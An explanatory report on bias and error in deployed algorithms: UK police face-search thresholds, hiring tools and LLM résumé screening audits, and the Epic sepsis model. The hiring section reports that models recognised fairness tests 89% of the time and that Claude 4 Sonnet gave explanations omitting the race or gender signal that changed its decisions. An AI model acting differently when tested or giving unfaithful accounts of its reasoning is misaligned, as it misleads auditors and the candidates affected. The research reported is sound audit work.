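An error rate that sounds negligible for one comparison can be large for a search. If p is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

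1 − (1 − p)^N, or approximately 1 − e^(−pN).

If the false match rate is one in a million, a search of a million photographs has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. That chance falls to about 10% if the rate is ten times lower, and a false match is almost certain if the rate is ten times higher. In a database of 19 million photographs, about the size of the one British police use, a rate of one in a million would produce an average of 19 false matches per search. Keeping the chance of any false match at 10% would require a rate of about one in 180 million.

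The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, and NIST warns that some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons. The risk also depends on who is in the database. A photograph of a West African woman will mostly produce false matches with other West African women, so her group's higher false match rate does more harm when the database contains many of them.

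Police often search without setting a minimum similarity score. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for an officer to review, even if the person they are looking for is not in the database. Judging these faces is harder than comparing two random photographs, because the software has picked the closest lookalikes from millions of people.

### The test of the British police's search tool

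All British police forces can search custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database still used a version from 2020, although Cognitec had updated the software several times since.

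The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested this version. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 photographs. Nearly all the photographs in the database were real custody images, and it had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

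Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of these searches that still returned somebody, and sensitivity is the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person.

| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
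|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White people | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sensitivity, everyone | 99.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| White men | 99.8% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
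| Black men | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The test included only 60 Black women, so the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Reporting only the average for Black people would have hidden how much of the false positive problem fell on Black women.

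These rates affect how far an officer should trust a result. Suppose one in ten of the people the police search for is in the database. By the formula for precision in the first section, more than 99% of the searches for white people that returned anyone at 0.80 would have found the right person, compared with about 53% for Black women.

The laboratory points out that a false match harms people in the database rather than the person in the crime photograph, because those who resemble that person may become suspects. It also recalculated the results for searches that followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.70, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong people. The laboratory's database had equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so the exact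 shares would differ in practice.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger. If it had the same mix of people and the police kept the threshold at 0.80, the formula for a search suggests that the false positive rate would rise from 0.04% to about 4% for white people and could approach 100% for Black people. A threshold that works well on 180,000 photographs may therefore be much too low for 19 million.

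### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test but raised the number of missed people from about 10 to 81 in every 1,000 who were in the database. The miss rates were also unequal, at 17% for Black men, 9.5% for white men and 1% for Asian men. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, so the strictest threshold is not necessarily the safest. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise because it kept sensitivity above 97% and the false positive rate for Black women near 1%.

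*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. After learning of the bias in September 2024, the council ordered a threshold increase large enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the month after issuing it.

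That fall is much steeper than the loss of true matches in the laboratory. Many of the lost leads may have been wrong people, whom the new threshold was meant to exclude. But poor photographs also lower the scores of true matches, so the threshold may have discarded many correct leads too. The published percentages do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. To find out, the police would need to follow a sample of searches and record which candidates turned out to be right.

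### Street footage and wrongful arrests

The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Investigators more often have a frame from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. This is a distribution shift, like the differences between hospitals' X-ray images. Grother shows that very low resolution can raise the similarity score between different people, and that turning the head away from the camera increases false matches and missed matches. The laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for photographs of different quality.

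Old custody photographs can be just as much of a problem. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner found a sizeable portion of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. Scotland's 2% match rate is far below the 56% in the English documents, but it may count confirmed matches rather than possible ones.

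The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved mistaken face recognition. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. The software had returned a false match, but officers could have ruled her out by watching the surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nine is a minimum because people may never learn that a face search led to their arrest.

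Wilding and Boffey write that British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Live cameras, which scan passers-by against a list of wanted people, have also produced false matches. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after a camera wrongly identified him.

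### What the Home Office and police did next

Home Office ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only about a week before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called "disappointing".

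When it published the test, the Home Office said that officers always check the results and look for other evidence before acting. It had also bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected to start using the replacement in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave the date as "from next year". In the same announcement, the Home Office promised independent tests for bias, a new watchdog and a specific law.

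Police forces reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how well the human checks worked. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several people. These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence of the old algorithm, that trained people would catch its mistakes.

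Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### The case for use and the case for a ban

The main police argument for face recognition is speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identification typically took minutes with a face search and around fourteen days without one. The force also used the technology to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and a court later jailed him for life. Quick, correct identification can prevent another attack and clear other suspects.

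The wider claims about crime are weaker. The Home Office credits a pilot of fixed live cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests and notes that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Live cameras are also a different tool from a search of old photographs.

Some critics want better safeguards, while others want the police to stop using face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, considers police use too dangerous even if the software is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A better algorithm would not answer this objection and might strengthen it, because a system that never erred could identify people wherever there was a camera. The evidence on error rates therefore cannot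 settle whether police use should be banned, but it is a strong reason not to use the 2020 software at a low threshold while a better algorithm is available.

In Britain, Big Brother Watch objected in *Spike in the use of retrospective facial recognition sparks privacy concerns* (2023) that police were keeping custody photographs of people who had not been convicted, despite a legal duty to delete them. Three years later, the inspectors still found photographs that forces should have deleted. Deleting them would also prevent some false matches, because a search cannot return someone whose photograph is not in the database.

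## Hiring software that learns from past hiring

Hiring software is trained on less reliable labels than those used in face recognition. A company's records show whom its managers chose, not who would have done the job best, so a model trained on those records can copy the managers' prejudices.

Amazon ran into this problem with a résumé scorer it began building in 2014. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on five people familiar with the project. The software learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men, and gave each applicant one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon knew that it was not rating men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The scorer marked down résumés containing the word "women's", often part of the name of a club or college, and preferred masculine language, according to Privacy International's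 *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* notes that it also put graduates of certain women's colleges at a disadvantage.

Amazon changed the software to treat the known terms as neutral, but could not rule out that the model would mark women down in other ways. It had abandoned the tool by early 2017. The results were also close to random, so the tool was failing to pick out good candidates too. Amazon published no figures, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

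### How a harmless word becomes a proxy

The scorer did not need a column for sex, because words on a résumé can indicate an applicant's sex. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally qualified women applied to a company, and its managers hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women. Netball appeared on the résumés of 80 of the women and 10 of the men, but the managers did not consider it when hiring.

| | Mention netball | Hired | Do not mention it | Hired |
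|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 12 (15%) | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| Men | 10 | 3 (30%) | 790 | 237 (30%) |
| Everyone | 90 | 15 (17%) | 910 | 255 (28%) |

Within each sex, playing netball predicts nothing. But a model that isn't given applicants' sex can learn only from the bottom row, where netball players did much worse than everyone else, so it scores applicants lower for playing netball.

Deleting the word "netball" would leave other words that correlate with gender. Suppose each of three words is three times as common on women's résumés as on men's, and they occur independently. An applicant who uses all three then has an 87% chance of being a woman, compared with 20% for a random applicant. Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the problem, because the same managers made the decisions in those records and the penalty helps the model predict them.

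### The four-fifths rule

A simple check is to compare outcomes using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of adverse impact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that the employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job.

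If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 22 of 100 women (22%), the ratio is 22/30, or 0.73, and the tool fails. If it had advanced two more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. With so few applicants, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Chance of so large a gap if both groups had equal prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 22 of 100 | 0.73 | About 14% |
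| 600 of 2,000 | 220 of 1,000 | 0.73 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tool in the last row passes the rule, although the gap is almost certainly real and deprives about 300 women of an interview. The ratio also makes a gap look small when a tool advances nearly everyone. If a tool advances 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, but the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

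### Changing only the name

A paired test can separate bias from differences in qualifications, which a ratio calculated from real applicants can't do. The researcher submits the same application twice and changes only a sign of group membership, usually the name. Economists first used this method on human recruiters. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points.

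Many employers now screen applications with large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen of these models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each, matched to real American job postings. Each model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers reveal anything about a preference. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate advanced, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and n the number of all pairs, then

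gap = (b − c) / n.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names. If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should have fallen on each side. The actual count is more than 13 standard deviations from that, so chance cannot explain it. Most later models have a gap in the opposite direction.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
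|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points for Black names | 0.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.0 points for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6 points for Black names | 0.7 points for women |

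Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine favoured Black names and none clearly favoured white ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from before 2024. Even the direction of that model's bias depends on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark built from real résumés, in which most models were biased against men in at least one industry and GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in all three tested.

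Most of these gaps are small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

A model can make many arbitrary decisions even when its average gap is zero. The model gpt-oss-120b showed no clear preference by race, but its answer differed between the two names in 12% of pairs, although it advanced only 13% of candidates overall. Some of these differences are probably random, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. They are still a robustness problem, because a candidate can lose an interview for a reason unrelated to the job.

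### Why the audits disagree

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the decision it is asked to make. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. Some models offered women around 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would conclude that such a model favoured women.

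Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found a gender pay gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten cases, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same wording for both on 300 résumés, the man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, and in one of four acting as senior experts. Much of the original gap therefore came from the difference in wording.

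Audits that use plain prompts find little bias in the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference fell short of the corrected threshold. To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some rankings. The method reliably detected the larger disparities, but not ones as small as the differences in dispute.

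The models also recognised when they were being tested. Every model ranked four applications as equal when they differed only in the name, but also when they differed only in a hobby, so a tie was no evidence of fairness towards racial groups in particular. When the researchers later asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The useful ranking results therefore came from disguised tests, in which the candidates also differed in quality. In these tests, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race did, and possibly more.

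In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles. They found little or no name bias, including with Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. An employer can reduce this effect by running each comparison in both orders.

### When company details undo an instruction against bias

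Telling a language model not to discriminate between job candidates works in simple tests but often fails when the prompt is more realistic, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added names that signalled race and gender to real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

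The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered Black candidates interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across the study, whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women, by up to 12 points.

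The gap stayed about the same after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain it. Asking the models to reason before they answered eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In a test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed when only the demographic signal changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who reviewed them one by one would have had no reason to object.

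The instruction against bias was not a robust fairness remedy. An employer who tested it on résumés alone and then added a company description would be using the model under untested conditions.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a vector of numbers, called an activation, and updates it through many layers. Concepts such as gender often correspond roughly to a direction among these vectors. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows for race:

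1. Run the model on invented scenarios about white and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number in the result by its usual spread, and scale the vector to length 1. The result, u, is the direction that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

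Because u has length 1, v′·u = b. If the white average along u were 4 and the Black average were 2, every activation's value along u would become 3. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint left some models unable to give valid answers.

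The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. Several models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those whose résumés mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Editing the race direction greatly reduced this preference, although the direction came from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges. Removing names from résumés would not have reduced it, because the colleges would still have served as a proxy for race. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

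This method requires access to the model's activations, so employers who rent a closed model over the internet can't use it. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They measured whether the model treated groups equally, not whether it picked better employees.

Some newer models behave similarly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used résumés from the same study to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Five favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, usually without giving this as a reason. Grok, however, often mentioned candidates' likely backgrounds.

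It is less clear whether the models of late 2026 would fail in the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gaps in Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, but they used minimal prompts without company descriptions, and Claude 4 Sonnet also looked fair under those conditions. Until someone repeats the test with realistic company details, an employer should test a model with the exact prompt it plans to use.

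### How reviewers respond to biased recommendations

Biased recommendations may affect hiring even when, as employers often say, a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They selected candidates of different races at similar rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it, up to 90% of the time. Roy and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that biased recommendations change reviewers' decisions.

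Telling reviewers to overrule the software more often might not help. Roy and colleagues also cite research which found that when managers made exceptions to test-based recommendations, the people they hired tended to stay for less time. A reviewer is most useful when they have information that the model lacks, such as a sample of the candidate's work. Reviewers may also do better if they judge the application before seeing the score.

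### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, which supplies more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 and says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Mobley and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Their main theory is disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. This theory doesn't require them to prove that Workday intended to discriminate. Private plaintiffs can still use it, although the president ordered federal agencies in 2025 to stop enforcing it.

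Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024 on the theory that a vendor acts as the employer's agent when it takes over part of the screening. In 2026, she also held that under California law such an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the claim against Workday does not depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). If the agent theory survives, one suit against a vendor could cover screening at hundreds of employers.

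The main rulings since then have concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove and with what evidence:

- In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. She reasoned that evidence common to all of them could show whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 people have joined.
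- In 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On 6 July she refused to let the company appeal immediately.
- On 1 June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The plaintiffs therefore cannot demand the company's own results.
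- On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed the claims under California law and a claim that the software can use gaps in employment as a proxy for illness or disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The technology could still be biased, because qualifications and work history can act as proxies for protected traits. The company also says it tests its products rigorously, but outsiders cannot check this while the results remain privileged.

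On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and refuse to let applicants sue as a class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that the three disputed features came from two companies, that each customer configures them separately, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. These objections are serious, because an applicant the software never scored cannot have lost a job through its scores.

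Workday also argues, less convincingly, that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end that way whether or not software is involved, so the matching outcomes are weak evidence about whether the features changed anyone's chances. A better approach would be to compare selection rates by group among similar applicants, or to run a paired test of the features.

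Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Job applicants took a different legal route in Kistler v. Eightfold, filed in January 2026 against a vendor that scores how well candidates match a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to learn about these reports and dispute errors in them without having to prove that the scores put any group at a disadvantage.

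## A sepsis alarm used across hundreds of hospitals

A hospital's records, like an employer's, partly reflect what the people in charge decided. They list the tests and treatments doctors ordered, and an order often reveals what the doctor already suspected. This is a problem for software meant to warn doctors about something they have not noticed.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognise early, because many other illnesses cause the same signs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, therefore offers hospitals a model that monitors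 every patient's record and raises an alarm for possible sepsis.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic developed version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model with data from three health systems and released it in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software reads the latest entries in the patient's record. These include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures.
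2. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. It turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a higher risk.
3. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert appears. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.
4. A nurse or doctor assesses the patient and decides whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics.

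To label the data for version 1, Epic counted a stay as a sepsis case if the hospital had billed it as one, and set the start of the illness at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill for sepsis differently, and a case that everyone missed has no intervention to record. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which can differ from whether and when a patient develops it.

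### How version 1 performed outside Epic's own tests

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of the American health authorities, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

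| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the sepsis patients it flagged were already getting antibiotics on time. It flagged 183 whose antibiotics were late, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

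Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would reduce false positives (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would do that, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and it could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Michigan's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range. The objection about definitions is stronger, since Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore comes from the label and part from the change of hospital.

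Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of these studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis scored 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the lowest rates (4.0% and 4.8%) both scored 0.72. A different base rate does not change AUROC by itself, so the patients must have differed in other ways. Hospitals with more sepsis probably treat sicker people, whose other illnesses also disturb their blood pressure and laboratory results.

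### How antibiotic orders flattered the model

Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a patient develops a fever and low blood pressure:

1. At 10:00 the patient's score is 4, below the threshold of 6.
2. At 10:10 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
3. At 10:20 the model reads the antibiotic order. The score rises to 9 and an alert appears.
4. At 11:00 laboratory results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis.

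In a standard test, the model's alert would count as 40 minutes of warning, even though the doctor acted ten minutes before it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reflect what someone already knew or suspected about the answer.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

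| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, Epic's model was no better than guessing. Part of the drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, which suggests that Epic's model relied on doctors' orders as well as on the patient's condition. This analysis is limited because doctors also order these tests for other reasons, and nobody can tell from the records which patients they would have missed without an alert.

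Antibiotic orders can also make a model less robust, because prescribing habits differ between hospitals and change over time. A weight that suited Epic's three health systems may be wrong elsewhere. One remedy is to remove such inputs before training. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for sepsis models at two German hospitals, where clinical staff listed the inputs that typically appear only after someone suspects sepsis.

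### More alerts and fewer patients in early 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alarm because nurses reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

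| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35%, alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer but sicker patients. The study counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so it does not show that the model got worse.

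The loss of healthier patients explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores. Many of these alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can itself damage organs. Kamran and colleagues cite research that found Epic's model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as other patients, despite the large difference in alerts. But a correct alert could still be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections, which need antibiotics. Pausing the alarm was therefore reasonable even without knowing how accurate it was.

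### Version 2 and its local thresholds

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ failure score. Hospitals can tune the model on data from their own past patients before they switch it on.

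Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
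|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site on every measure. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. These results strongly support replacing version 1, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

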